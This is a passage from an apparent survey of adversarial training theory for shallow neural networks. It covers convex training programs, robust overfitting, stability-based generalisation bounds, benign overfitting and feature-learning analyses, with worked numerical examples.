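Extra width cannot compensate for a large radius in this proof. The time for which the weights stay close to their starting values grows like √m, but so does the starting loss, because of the IBP gap. If q is the allowed probability of failure, the proof as written requires, up to constants,

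ρ < q²λ²/(d^{2.5}n⁴) and m ≥ ( d^{1.5}n⁴ / (q²λ² − ρd^{2.5}n⁴) )².

The printed theorem has n³ in the first condition and a plus sign in the second, neither of which matches the proof. For 100 images of 28 × 28 pixels, with q = 0.1, λ = 1 and all constants equal to 1, the radius must be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even at ρ = 0, the width must be about 5 × 10²⁸.

Experiments show a similar limit at much larger radii. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten twos from fives, with a fixed radius and 70 passes through the data. At ρ = 0.04, the IBP error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, the most that fitted on their graphics card. At larger radii, training ended near 50% error, which is no better than guessing. People usually start IBP training at ρ = 0 and raise the radius gradually, but the theorem doesn't cover this schedule.

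### Convex programs with fixed activation patterns

A convex program has no bad local minima, so a solver can find its lowest value from any starting point. Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that the ordinary training problem for a two-layer ReLU network has an equivalent convex program when both layers are trainable and the squared weights are penalized.

ReLU is difficult to handle because a unit's output depends on which training examples activate it. The convex program lists every possible on/off pattern across the n examples and gives each pattern its own weight vectors. For a given pattern, a unit's contribution a_r σ(w_r·x) is either zero or (a_r w_r)·x, which is linear in the product v = a_r w_r. One linear constraint per example ensures that the vector produces its pattern. The best solution needs at most n + 1 hidden units.

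Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, extend this to adversarial training. They require each unit to keep the same on/off state over the whole allowed set around each training example. For an ℓ∞ attack, the constraint on a weight vector v at example k is

|v·x_k| ≥ ρ‖v‖₁, with the sign of v·x_k fixed by the pattern.

The network is then linear within each allowed set, so the worst attack has the same formula as for a linear classifier. If θ_k is the sum of the active weight vectors at example k, counted with the signs of their output weights, the worst-case hinge loss is

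max(0, 1 − y_k θ_k·x_k + ρ‖θ_k‖₁).

The objective and the constraint are both convex in the weight vectors, so solving the program gives a network whose worst-case training loss is known exactly. Bai and colleagues prove a similar result for the logistic loss.

However, the program excludes networks with units that switch inside an allowed set, and one of these networks might have a lower worst-case loss. The program's optimum is therefore an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss that a two-layer network can reach. This restriction is not always severe. The previous section's network with two hidden units per example satisfies a similar restriction, since its units do not switch inside the allowed sets on the unit sphere.

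A more serious obstacle is the number of patterns. For n examples of rank r, there can be up to 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r of them even without an attack. This is about 11,000 for 40 points in the plane, but about 10¹⁵⁶ for 600 images with 147 dimensions. Bai and colleagues therefore use a small random sample of patterns. They prove that if the sample is large enough, with high probability one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss. For 600 examples, about 12,000 patterns are enough to ensure with 90% probability that another random pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss.

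This is weaker than being close to the optimum. The useful patterns could be so rare that a random draw almost never finds one, even if using them would make the loss much lower.

Their main robust test used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 dimensions, with 36 patterns and therefore at most 72 hidden units. The convex program gave higher accuracy than PGD training, on clean images and under attack. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it solves a restricted problem, so PGD training evidently did not find the best weights. PGD training also sometimes oscillated.

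Larger problems take a lot of computation. In ordinary training on 11,809 handwritten digits with 24 patterns, a general-purpose convex solver took about four hours, while gradient descent took 74 seconds. Bai and colleagues' solver took 13 minutes but gave a less precise solution.

A lower training loss did not always improve test accuracy. With the squared loss, the general-purpose solver reached a training loss of 1.1 and a test accuracy of 71.0%, while gradient descent reached a training loss of 422 and a test accuracy of 98.9%. With the logistic loss, test accuracy was 98.2% for the solver and 98.9% for gradient descent.

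### Quadratic units, where the program is exact

Replacing ReLU with a quadratic activation removes the need to list patterns. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) uses σ(z) = 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47, a rough approximation of ReLU. The network is then a quadratic function of its input, however many hidden units it has. The minimum of a quadratic over an ℓ2 ball can be computed efficiently, even if the quadratic is not convex.

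Kuelbs and colleagues turn this into a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose variables include matrices with no negative eigenvalues. They prove that its optimum equals the lowest regularised worst-case loss the original network can reach. The theorem requires hidden weight vectors of norm 1, a penalty on the absolute output weights, a convex loss that never increases with the score, and enough hidden units (2(d + 1) always suffice). Solving the program therefore solves both loops exactly in polynomial time, without any assumption about the data.

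The ℓ2 ball is essential because, with an ℓ∞ attack, even finding the worst input for a fixed quadratic network is NP-hard. The maximum cut construction from the section on gradient attacks proves this, with (x_i − x_j)² in place of |x_i − x_j|.

The matrices also become large. For 28 × 28 images, the two main ones have about 617,000 free entries in total. Kuelbs and colleagues solved the exact program on two small standard datasets, one of breast cancer samples and one of radar signals. On the cancer data, the robust network kept 76% accuracy under an FGSM attack of size 0.9, while a network from the non-robust convex program fell to 15%. This was an ℓ∞ attack, so the ℓ2 theorem does not directly cover it.

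They also retrained the last two layers of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, using approximate versions that run on graphics cards. Robust accuracy rose well above that of the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss. Even an exact solution would guarantee robustness only to changes in the inputs of those two layers, and a small change in the image could still cause a large change in those inputs.

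### Improving a network that is already trained

Sampling patterns at random can give a worse network than gradient descent. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) avoids this by taking the patterns from a network that is already trained. Its objective is the squared prediction error plus a penalty on L², where L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A semidefinite program gives L, since computing the exact constant is NP-hard. An ℓ2 attack of radius ρ can change the prediction by at most Lρ, so a prediction with error e has an absolute error of at most |e| + Lρ under any such attack.

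Minimising this objective over all the weights is not convex. It becomes convex if the output weights, the activation patterns on the training data and some auxiliary variables in the Lipschitz bound stay fixed. The original network satisfies these restrictions, so the solution cannot have a higher objective than the original. The method then alternates between updating the auxiliary variables and solving for the hidden weights. Yin and Lesage-Landry prove that the objective never rises and that it converges, though not necessarily to the global minimum.

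They tested networks with 100 hidden units on four small regression datasets and one synthetic function. Starting from networks trained with an earlier Lipschitz-regularised method, the convex step lowered the objective by an average of 3.7% to 7.5%, depending on the dataset. When they kept a random 50 of the 100 patterns, the objective rose on all five datasets and more than doubled on two of them. With an ordinary weight penalty instead of the Lipschitz penalty, sampling half of the patterns helped on two datasets and hurt on three. The choice of patterns can therefore matter a lot, even when all the candidates come from a trained network.

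Robustness under PGD improved less consistently. On a dataset of computer hardware, the convex step gave the lowest median error at every attack size, whichever method had trained the original network. On the other three real datasets, it did so only for some of the original training methods.

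## From training loss to errors on new data

A network can have zero worst-case training loss and still fail on new inputs. The earlier network with two hidden units per training example is an extreme case. It outputs zero at any point further than D − ρ from every training input, where D is the smallest distance between two training inputs. In high dimensions, most new inputs are at least D from every training input, so the network outputs zero on them with or without an attack.

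The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. One way to bound it is to show that it is small for every network that training could reach. The other is to show that the trained weights hardly depend on any single training example.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks usually improve on test data, or at least do not get worse, as their training error falls to zero. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then climbed to 51.4% while the robust training error kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. The network still resists PGD on the training images as it gets worse on new ones, which distinguishes robust overfitting from the sudden collapse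 of FGSM training described earlier.

| Dataset and PGD attack | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where the error on held-out data was lowest. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best weights of the whole run. Early stopping also accounted for most of the apparent progress since PGD training. TRADES, a newer method, had a published error of 43.4%, but its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. Plain PGD training with early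 stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture. Weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier did help, lowering the error to 40.2% when combined with early stopping.

Wider networks had lower robust test errors, but the error was still higher with the final weights than with the best ones. Making the network larger and training it longer therefore have different effects, although both allow it to fit the training data more closely.

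Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares attack radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds much milder overfitting at the smallest radius. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, reduced it by smoothing the network during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that none of the proposed explanations identifies a fundamental flaw in adversarial training. In its experiments, robust overfitting disappeared when the attack maximised a wrong class's lead over the correct class instead of the training loss. Robust overfitting mostly harms accuracy on attacked inputs. Li and Li (2023) point out that accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images stays above 80% while robust accuracy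 is only about 50%.

### An exact attack and early stopping

Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible worst-case test loss if training stops early and the attack always finds the worst input. They make almost no assumptions about the data. Inputs must lie in the unit ball, but labels may be noisy. The attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ρ.

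The network has ReLU units, standard Gaussian starting weights and output weights of ±b/√m, where b is a scale that one can choose. Let Z be any reference weights, and let R be at least 1, ηb and the distance from the starting weights to Z. Training stops when the weights are more than 2R from the start, or after T steps, and returns the weights with the lowest worst-case training loss up to then. With high probability, their worst-case test loss is at most 2/(2 − ηb²) times

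(worst-case test loss of the linearised network with weights Z) + R²/(ηT) + bR(d + √(ρm))/√n + bR^{4/3}d^{1/3}/m^{1/6},

up to constants and logarithms in the last three terms. The first of these is the optimisation error from the regret argument. The second is the generalisation gap, and the third is the error from treating the network as linear in its weights.

The proof uses the generalisation bound twice, to show that the test loss is close to the training loss for both the trained network and Z. Since the trained network's training loss is not much above Z's, its test loss is not much above Z's either.

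The term √(ρm) is specific to adversarial training. An attacker can change which hidden units are on, and a crude bound on this effect would grow linearly with m and would not shrink with more data. Li and Telgarsky improve this bound. They observe that two networks with similar weights respond similarly to the same alteration, so checking a finite grid of weights is enough. The width must still be well below n/ρ for the gap to be small, but large enough to keep the linearisation error small.

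Their corollary shows how to satisfy both conditions. Let Q measure the complexity of an infinitely wide network whose worst-case test loss is within ε of the optimum. Up to constants, logarithms and factors of d, the trained network comes within order ε of the optimum if

- b is about ε and η is about 1/ε;
- T is at least Q²/ε²;
- m is at least Q⁸/ε⁸;
- n is at least Q²/ε² times the larger of 1 and ρm.

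For Q = 1, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this means 100 million hidden units and 500 million training examples. Restoring the factors of d multiplies both numbers by d², or about 600,000 for 28 × 28 images. Q = 1 is also optimistic, because no score can then exceed 1/2, which keeps the logistic loss at 0.47 or more on every example.

A second corollary sets the width, number of steps, scale and step size without knowledge of Q. With m = √n, T = n, b = n^{−1/6} and η = n^{1/6}, the worst-case test loss converges to the optimum as n grows. But with these values, the linearisation error in the theorem shrinks only like n^{−1/36}, so halving it takes about 69 billion times as many examples.

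Li and Telgarsky acknowledge that their stopping rule probably ends training long before robust overfitting begins. The rule keeps the weights near their starting values, where the proof works. They also leave open whether the generalisation gap has to grow with width. Such growth would be hard to reconcile with the experiments in which wider networks did better.

### A nearly optimal loss with the wrong threshold

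A nearly optimal worst-case loss does not guarantee a nearly optimal robust test error. In Li and Telgarsky's example, the input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the label is an independent coin flip, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. Always predicting +1 achieves the lowest possible robust error, which is 1/2. The lowest possible worst-case logistic loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, which a model achieves by giving every input a score of zero.

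Now take a function g with g(1) = 0.01 and g(−1) = −0.01, and values in between elsewhere. Whatever the label, the attacker can choose the input whose score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1. Yet the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^{0.01}) ≈ 0.698, only 0.005 above the optimum. (The paper gives the average of the losses at 0.01 and −0.01, but the attacker can always obtain the higher one. The conclusion is the same.)

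Moving the threshold fixes this. If the classifier predicts +1 whenever g is at least −0.02, instead of at least 0, it predicts +1 everywhere and its robust error returns to 1/2.

This works in general because the worst-case convex loss equals an integral, over all thresholds t, of the robust classification error at threshold t, with weights on the two labels that depend on t. A function with nearly optimal loss must therefore do well at most thresholds, though it can fail badly at a few, and zero may be one of them. For the logistic loss, the theorem gives

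robust error at the best threshold − lowest possible robust error ≤ √(1.5 × excess worst-case loss).

An excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 12 percentage points of extra error. To guarantee at most one percentage point, the excess loss must be below 0.00007.

### How much one training example matters

*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) uses the second approach to the generalisation gap. Suppose that training runs on two datasets that differ in a single example, and let Δ be the largest possible distance between the resulting weights. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the weights, the expected gap is at most LΔ. This holds because a new example and a training example come from the same distribution and differ only in that the training example influenced the weights.

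To bound Δ, let W and W' be the weights of the two runs at some step, with gradients g and g'. After the update, their squared distance is

‖W − W'‖² − 2η(g − g')·(W − W') + η²‖g − g'‖².

Suppose first that both runs see the same data. If the loss is convex, the middle term can only bring the weights closer. If the loss is also smooth and η is small, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the distance between the runs never grows. When the data differ in one example, that example adds at most 2ηL/n to the distance per step, which gives Δ ≤ 2LηT/n.

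But the worst-case loss has kinks, and near a kink nothing cancels the last term. For example, if the loss is |θ|, two runs at θ = 0.001 and θ = −0.001 have gradients of 1 and −1. A step of size 0.1 moves them to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Each step can add up to 4η²L² to the squared distance, which over T steps adds a term of order η√T to Δ. Xing and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for some smooth convex losses under attack, so a better proof could not remove the extra term in general.

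Reducing both the gap and the optimisation error to order 1/√n requires about n² steps of size n^{−3/2}, or 2.5 billion steps for 50,000 images. Xing and colleagues consider this impractical and suggest adding random noise to the weights and inputs during training, so that the weights rarely land near a kink. They prove that this improves stability for several linear models.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that the term η√T does not depend on the attack radius. It stays the same as ρ goes to zero, although adversarial training then turns into ordinary training. Their alternative starts from the fact that the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump by at most 2Cρ at a kink, where C bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. For a loss that is convex in the weights, the expected gap is then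 at most

L(2Cρ + 2L/n)·ηT.

With all constants equal to 1, the term ρηT is smaller than η√T for up to 1/ρ² steps, or 400 steps at ρ = 0.05. For longer runs the older bound is better.

The term with ρ does not shrink as n grows, and Xiao and colleagues take this to explain robust overfitting. This explanation fits the milder overfitting at small radii. But an upper bound that rises with T does not show that the test error rises, and the bound for ordinary training, 2L²ηT/n, also rises with T. The lower bounds are for specially constructed losses and datasets. A later paper, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, instead attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD, because a small change in the gradient can flip its sign and greatly change the altered input.

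### Stability for two-layer networks

Most of these bounds assume that the loss is convex in the weights. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) extends them to two-layer networks with a smooth activation, logistic loss and output weights of ±1/√m. The inputs must be bounded, but the data, attack set and starting weights are otherwise arbitrary. At every step, the attack must reach a loss within κ of the maximum on every training example.

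If the inputs have norm at most 1 and the activation's slope changes at a rate of at most H (1/4 for softplus), then adding H‖W‖²/(2√m) to the worst-case loss makes it convex. This near-convexity changes the distance calculation in two ways. The middle term can now push the runs apart, but only by a factor of about 1 + 2Hη/√m per step. Over T steps this stays bounded if m is at least H²η²T². An inexact attack also adds up to about 4ηκ to the squared distance at each step. The result is

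Δ = O( η√T + ηT/n + √(κηT) ).

The gap is in fact proportional to the loss, because the slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. Zhang, Wang and Arora use this to compare the trained network with any fixed weights W* at distance D from the start. With η of order 1/√T, a width of at least order T, and T at most of order n² and 1/κ², some step of training has an expected worst-case test loss of at most

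1.1 × (worst-case test loss of W*) + O( (D² + 1)/√T ).

The guarantee is therefore useful only if a robust network exists near the starting weights. In the lazy-training experiments described earlier, the weights of networks for 28 × 28 images had to move a total distance of about 25 to resist PGD at radius 0.2. With D = 25 and all constants equal to 1, reducing D²/√T to 0.1 requires 39 million steps, a similar number of hidden units and an attack within 0.00016 of the maximum. These figures indicate only the scale, because the experiments used ReLU. The theorem allows training to start from a pre-trained network, which could make D much smaller.

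The condition on κ is hard to check, since PGD gives no estimate of how far it is from the maximum.

Extra width never worsens this bound, but it increases Li and Telgarsky's. Their argument has to cover every network within a certain distance of the initial one, and greater width gives the attacker more ways to exploit differences between those networks. A stability argument covers only the weights that training reaches. The factor 1.1 matters when labels are noisy. If the best worst-case loss is 0.5, the bound cannot go below 0.55. The factor can be as low as 1 + ε, but this requires about 1/ε⁴ steps, 1/ε² examples and an attack within ε³ of the maximum. With a fresh example at every step, the factor disappears because training never reuses data.

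### Smoothing the loss with a Moreau envelope

The term η√T comes from kinks, so smoothing the worst-case training loss should remove it. The Moreau envelope of a loss F is

M(W) = min over U of { F(U) + ‖U − W‖²/(2λ) }.

The envelope M replaces the loss at W with the minimum, over all points U, of the loss at U plus a penalty for the distance between U and W. For F(θ) = |θ|, the envelope is θ²/(2λ) when |θ| is at most λ and |θ| − λ/2 otherwise, so a parabola replaces the kink and the minimum stays at zero. The gradient of M is (W − U*)/λ, where U* is the minimising U. In the example with two runs at 0.001 and −0.001, U* is 0 for both, and a gradient step with η at most λ brings them closer together instead of pushing them apart.

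Zhang, Wang and Arora prove that gradient descent on the envelope has Δ of order ηT/n, plus ηT√(κ'/λ) if each minimisation over U is accurate only to within κ'. This removes the η√T term, but their final corollary has the same rate as before. The benefit appears when the target is a factor of 1 + ε instead of 1.1. With D and all constants equal to 1, the theorem then requires about 1/ε² steps on the envelope, instead of 1/ε⁴ steps of plain adversarial training. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100 million.

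Each step takes much more computation, though, because finding U* is itself an adversarial training problem. At ε = 0.01, κ' has to be about 10⁻¹⁰. The standard worst-case rate for such problems then implies about 100 million inner steps per outer step, which more than cancels the saving.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, give a version that needs less computation. It runs a limited number of ordinary training steps on F(U) + ‖U − W‖²/(2λ), then moves W part of the way towards the result. This is close to averaging the weights over the run, a common way to reduce robust overfitting. In their experiments, the method largely prevented the late fall in robust test accuracy, but a sizeable gap between training and test accuracy remained. They attribute this to a shortage of data, which is consistent with the benefit of the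 500,000 extra images.

### When fitting wrong labels does no harm

Adversarial training can go wrong by fitting mislabelled examples. To resist attack at a mislabelled input, the network has to give the wrong label throughout the ball of radius ρ around it. An attacker can then push any new input within 2ρ of the mislabelled one into this ball. A larger ρ makes more new inputs vulnerable to this attack, but none are vulnerable if new inputs are always far from the training data.

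Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, study data in which each input is x = yμ + ξ, where y is the true label, μ is a fixed vector and ξ is random noise with independent coordinates. A small fraction of the training labels are wrong. Their theorem covers ReLU and some smooth activations. It assumes that the dimension exceeds both n‖μ‖² and n², up to constants and logarithms, that the attack is exact with an ℓ2 radius of at most ‖μ‖, and that the starting weights are very small. It also requires further conditions on ‖μ‖.

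They prove that adversarial training reaches zero robust training error, wrong labels included, and that the worst-case training loss goes to zero. For small enough ρ, the robust test error is nevertheless at most

noise rate + 2·exp( −c(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ρ)² ),

where c and C are constants. This is benign overfitting: the network fits every wrong label but does almost as well on new data as the label noise permits. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, had proved the corresponding result for ordinary training.

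A linear classifier shows why this is possible. Let n = 100, d = 100,000 and ‖μ‖ = 15, with standard Gaussian noise ξ_i and 10 wrong labels. One gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to w = Σ y_i x_i, where the y_i include the wrong labels. The 10 wrong labels cancel 10 of the 90 right ones, so w = 80μ + Σ y_i ξ_i, which has length about 3,380.

- On a mislabelled training input, w's own copy of that input adds about 100,000 to the signed score, while the 80μ subtracts about 18,000. An attack of radius 5 subtracts another 16,900, so the wrong label survives easily.
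- On a new input, the 80μ contributes about 18,000 in the right direction. The noise terms in w are nearly perpendicular to the new noise, so they contribute only random variation with a standard deviation of about 3,380.

An attack of radius 2 changes the classifier's prediction on only about 0.05% of new inputs, so the robust test error is about 10%, which is the noise rate, and the overfitting is benign. At radius 5, the same classifier overfits badly. Its robust test error is about 44%, although its robust training error is still zero.

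Wang, Zhang and Arora argue that their theorem does not contradict robust overfitting, because it covers only small radii and a particular kind of data. Image datasets differ from that data mainly in failing the condition on dimension. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input dimensions, while n² is 2.5 billion. They suggest that medical data, with few patients and many measurements, is a better match.

Similar results exist for other models. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves near-optimal test errors for linear classifiers, though Wang, Zhang and Arora object that the proof does not establish a small robust training error. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers a simplified version of the transformers used in image recognition.

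Ordinary training can produce a model that does well on clean test inputs but is vulnerable to attack. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this can happen with the smallest-norm linear model that fits noisy data, even when the true function is robust. They find the same for two-layer networks near their starting weights. Robustness can also depend on the choice of model. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) constructs data on which every linear classifier that fits the training set is vulnerable on a fixed share of inputs, while a different representation of the same data allows a classifier without this weakness.

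### Comparing the assumptions

| Result | Attack in training | Data | Network and width | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Telgarsky | Exact | Any, in the unit ball | ReLU; m at least Q⁸/ε⁸ but well below n/ρ | When the weights are 2R from the start, or after T steps |
| Xing and colleagues | Altered inputs close to the worst ones | Any | Loss convex in the weights | About n² very small steps |
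| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | Any error up to order ρ | Any | Mainly losses convex in the weights | Bound on the gap grows like ρηT |
| Zhang, Wang and Arora | Loss within κ of the maximum | Any bounded data, with a robust network near the start | Smooth activation; m at least of order η²T² | At most of order n² and 1/κ² steps |
| Wang, Zhang and Arora | Exact | Two noisy clusters, with d far above n² | ReLU or smooth; for ReLU, m at least of order log n | No upper limit |

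Only the last theorem allows training to continue indefinitely, and it assumes data on which overfitting is harmless. Zhang, Wang and Arora's guarantee applies to the best step of the run, but they give no rule for finding that step. In practice, one can find it with a held-out set. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of an error rate near 47% is about 1.6 percentage points. But the held-out error is also measured with an attack such as PGD, so it can miss the same weaknesses that the attack missed during training.

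## What adversarial training learns on structured data

Feature-learning analyses are meant to describe what the hidden units compute, which a bound on the loss does not. They assume a simple model of how the data are generated, let the weights move far from their random starting values, and track how closely each unit's weight vector comes to match each component of the data model. The near-initialisation theorems cannot do this, because in their setting the weights stay almost random. However, every conclusion of a feature-learning analysis depends on the data model, and two reasonable models can lead to opposite conclusions about whether ordinary training is already robust.

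### Sparse data and dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use a sparse-coding model, in which each input combines a few entries from a large dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ.

The features are the columns M_1, ..., M_d of the matrix M, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero. Each nonzero entry is positive or negative with equal probability and has an absolute value between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of w*·z, where every entry of w* has an absolute value of order 1. The noise ξ may be longer than the signal.

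A linear classifier is not robust on such data. Even without noise, its score is typically of order 1 while its gradient has length of order √d, so an ℓ2 attack of order 1/√d flips the label. A better classifier ignores every feature whose inner product with x is below 1/(2√k). An attacker with radius ρ well below 1/√k cannot push an absent feature over this threshold, and can shift the k present features by at most about ρ√k in total. With d = 1,000,000 and k = d^{0.36} ≈ 145, the threshold raises the tolerable radius from about 0.001 to somewhat below 0.083.

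The network can represent the better classifier. It has slightly more than d hidden units, each contributing σ(w_r·x − b) − σ(−w_r·x − b), where σ is a slightly smoothed ReLU. The threshold b rises on a fixed schedule during training.

Ordinary training starts with a race. At random starting weights, a few units line up slightly better than usual with one feature, and gradient descent amplifies this lead until the feature dominates the unit. The accuracy stays around 50% meanwhile. Then the loss falls, and every unit picks up something else as well. Because y(w*·z) is never negative, the average gradient step always has a positive component along Mw*, the label-weighted sum of all the features. Up to scale and constants, a typical unit that won a single feature ends up as

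w_r ≈ M_j + (k/d) Σ_{j'≠j} w*_{j'} M_{j'}.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture. It changes a unit's response to an ordinary input by only about k/d, so nothing in ordinary training removes it. But an attack of length ρ along −yMw* shifts each unit by about ρk/√d. With about k features present, the total shift is ρk²/√d, which is k times the shift possible with the pure features alone.

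This rough count also shows that the effect appears slowly when k = d^{0.36}, the case covered by the paper's main ℓ2 theorems. At ρ = 1/√k, the total shift is d^{0.04}, while the score is of order 1. The shift is about 1.7 when d is one million and reaches 10 only when d is 10²⁵. The theorem is asymptotic in d, and larger values of k give a clearer separation.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training reaches almost perfect accuracy on new inputs, but its robust test error is close to 100% for perturbations of radius slightly below 1/√k. Using more data, training for longer or penalising large weights does not reduce this error. The damaging perturbation depends only on the data, which explains why adversarial examples for one network also fool others trained independently.

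Adversarial training then starts from this network. For any attack that varies smoothly with the input and has radius at most k^{−(0.5+c)}, where c is a small constant, the network learns to resist that attack on new data after about k^{2+c}/η steps. If training uses the fast gradient method, the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM, the robust test error against every attack of that radius tends to zero. The regret theorems for wide networks give no such guarantee. One likely reason that training with the fast gradient method is enough here is that, within the radius, the threshold keeps a purified unit for an absent feature from switching on, so the score is almost linear and a single gradient step is almost the worst attack.

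The total squared change in the weights during adversarial training is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. Training keeps the features and removes the mixtures, which is why the process is called "feature purification".

On this data, the network must move its features to become robust. When M is the identity and there is no noise, a linear classifier labels every clean input correctly. Yet for k a small power of d, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no function in the network's neural tangent kernel class, at any width polynomial in d, can have a robust test error much below 50%, even at an ℓ∞ radius of k^{−100}. Adversarially training the network itself makes it robust to perturbations of radius about k^{−1.75}. This does not conflict with the existence proofs for networks near their starting weights, because those proofs concern training examples.

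Experiments on CIFAR-10 support parts of the theory, which covers two-layer networks. After ordinary training, a much deeper network, ResNet-34, reached 93.9% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 45.7% when started from random weights and 46.0% when started from the ordinarily trained weights, so starting from trained weights, as the theorem does, did not reduce robust accuracy here. Images also decompose into sparse combinations of an adversarially trained network's first-layer features, using on average about 4% of the features or fewer.

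The evidence for purification itself is less clear. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the later layers of a ResNet-34 ordinarily and then adversarially, and found that most filters changed direction only a little during adversarial training. But they stopped adversarial training as soon as the network's accuracy matched that of a reference network, because longer training with weight decay might change individual filters too much. The small change is therefore partly due to when they stopped.

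### Strong rare features and weak common ones

In the sparse-coding model, ordinary training learns the right features but contaminates them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) describes data on which ordinary training mainly learns the wrong features.

Each input consists of many patches, and each class y has two perpendicular features. A patch contains either the robust feature u_y with strength α or the non-robust feature v_y with strength β, plus Gaussian noise. Robust features are much stronger (α ≫ β) but occur in few patches, like the ears of a cat. Non-robust features are weak but common, like the texture of its fur, and the sum of β³ over their patches is much larger than the sum of α³ over the robust patches. The attack radius is about β, so an ℓ∞ attacker can erase a non-robust feature or replace it with another class's, but can only reduce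 a robust one.

The model is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. Its activation is a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero and linear further out. Filters that match only the u's and filters that match only the v's can both bring the ordinary training loss close to zero, so a low loss does not determine which kind the network learns.

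The speed of learning does. Write a filter as A·u + B·v plus small terms. While the weights are small,

- A grows at a rate proportional to A² Σα³;
- B grows at a rate proportional to B² Σβ³.

Li and Li simulated inputs with one strong patch (α = 2) and fifteen weak ones (β = 1), which makes the sums 8 for A and 15 for B. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square diverges in finite time, so a modest advantage lets one quantity become large while the other is still small. If A and B start equal, A has grown by a factor of only 15/7 ≈ 2.1 when B diverges. In training, the loss becomes small once B is large, and both then almost stop growing.

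In adversarial training, the attack takes one gradient step to lower the correct class's score and clips the result to the allowed radius. This multiplies the growth rate of B by about

(1 − min{ ρ/β, c·ΣB³ })³,

where the sum runs over the filters and c is proportional to the attack's step size. The rate for A has the same form. At first the weights are so small that the gradient step hardly changes the input, and training proceeds as if there were no attack. Once ΣB³ reaches about 1/c, the attack erases the weak feature completely and B stops growing. A continues, because the attack can remove only a fraction ρ/α of the strong feature. With the simulation's radius of 1.2, at least 40% of that feature survives, so A grows at no less than 0.4³ ≈ 6% of its normal rate.

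The simulation showed both phases. For about 150 steps, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy under PGD, and then robust accuracy began to rise. The theorem covers training from random weights when d is large. After adversarial training, the network classifies every training example correctly under every allowed alteration and its robust test error is close to zero, whereas ordinary training leaves a robust test error close to 100%.

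Tracking only A and B leaves out part of what an ℓ∞ attacker can do. Each starting weight has variance 1/d, so an attacker can shift a filter's response by about 0.8ρ√d through coordinates that carry no feature. A robust network must also shrink the weights on those coordinates, or have a strong feature large enough to outweigh their effect.

The conclusion about ordinary training is sensitive to the numbers chosen for the data model. With two strong patches and fourteen weak ones, the sums become 16 and 14, and ordinary training would favour the robust feature. Much of the conclusion is therefore built into the data model, although the existence of adversarial examples in practice suggests that the assumption is in the right direction.

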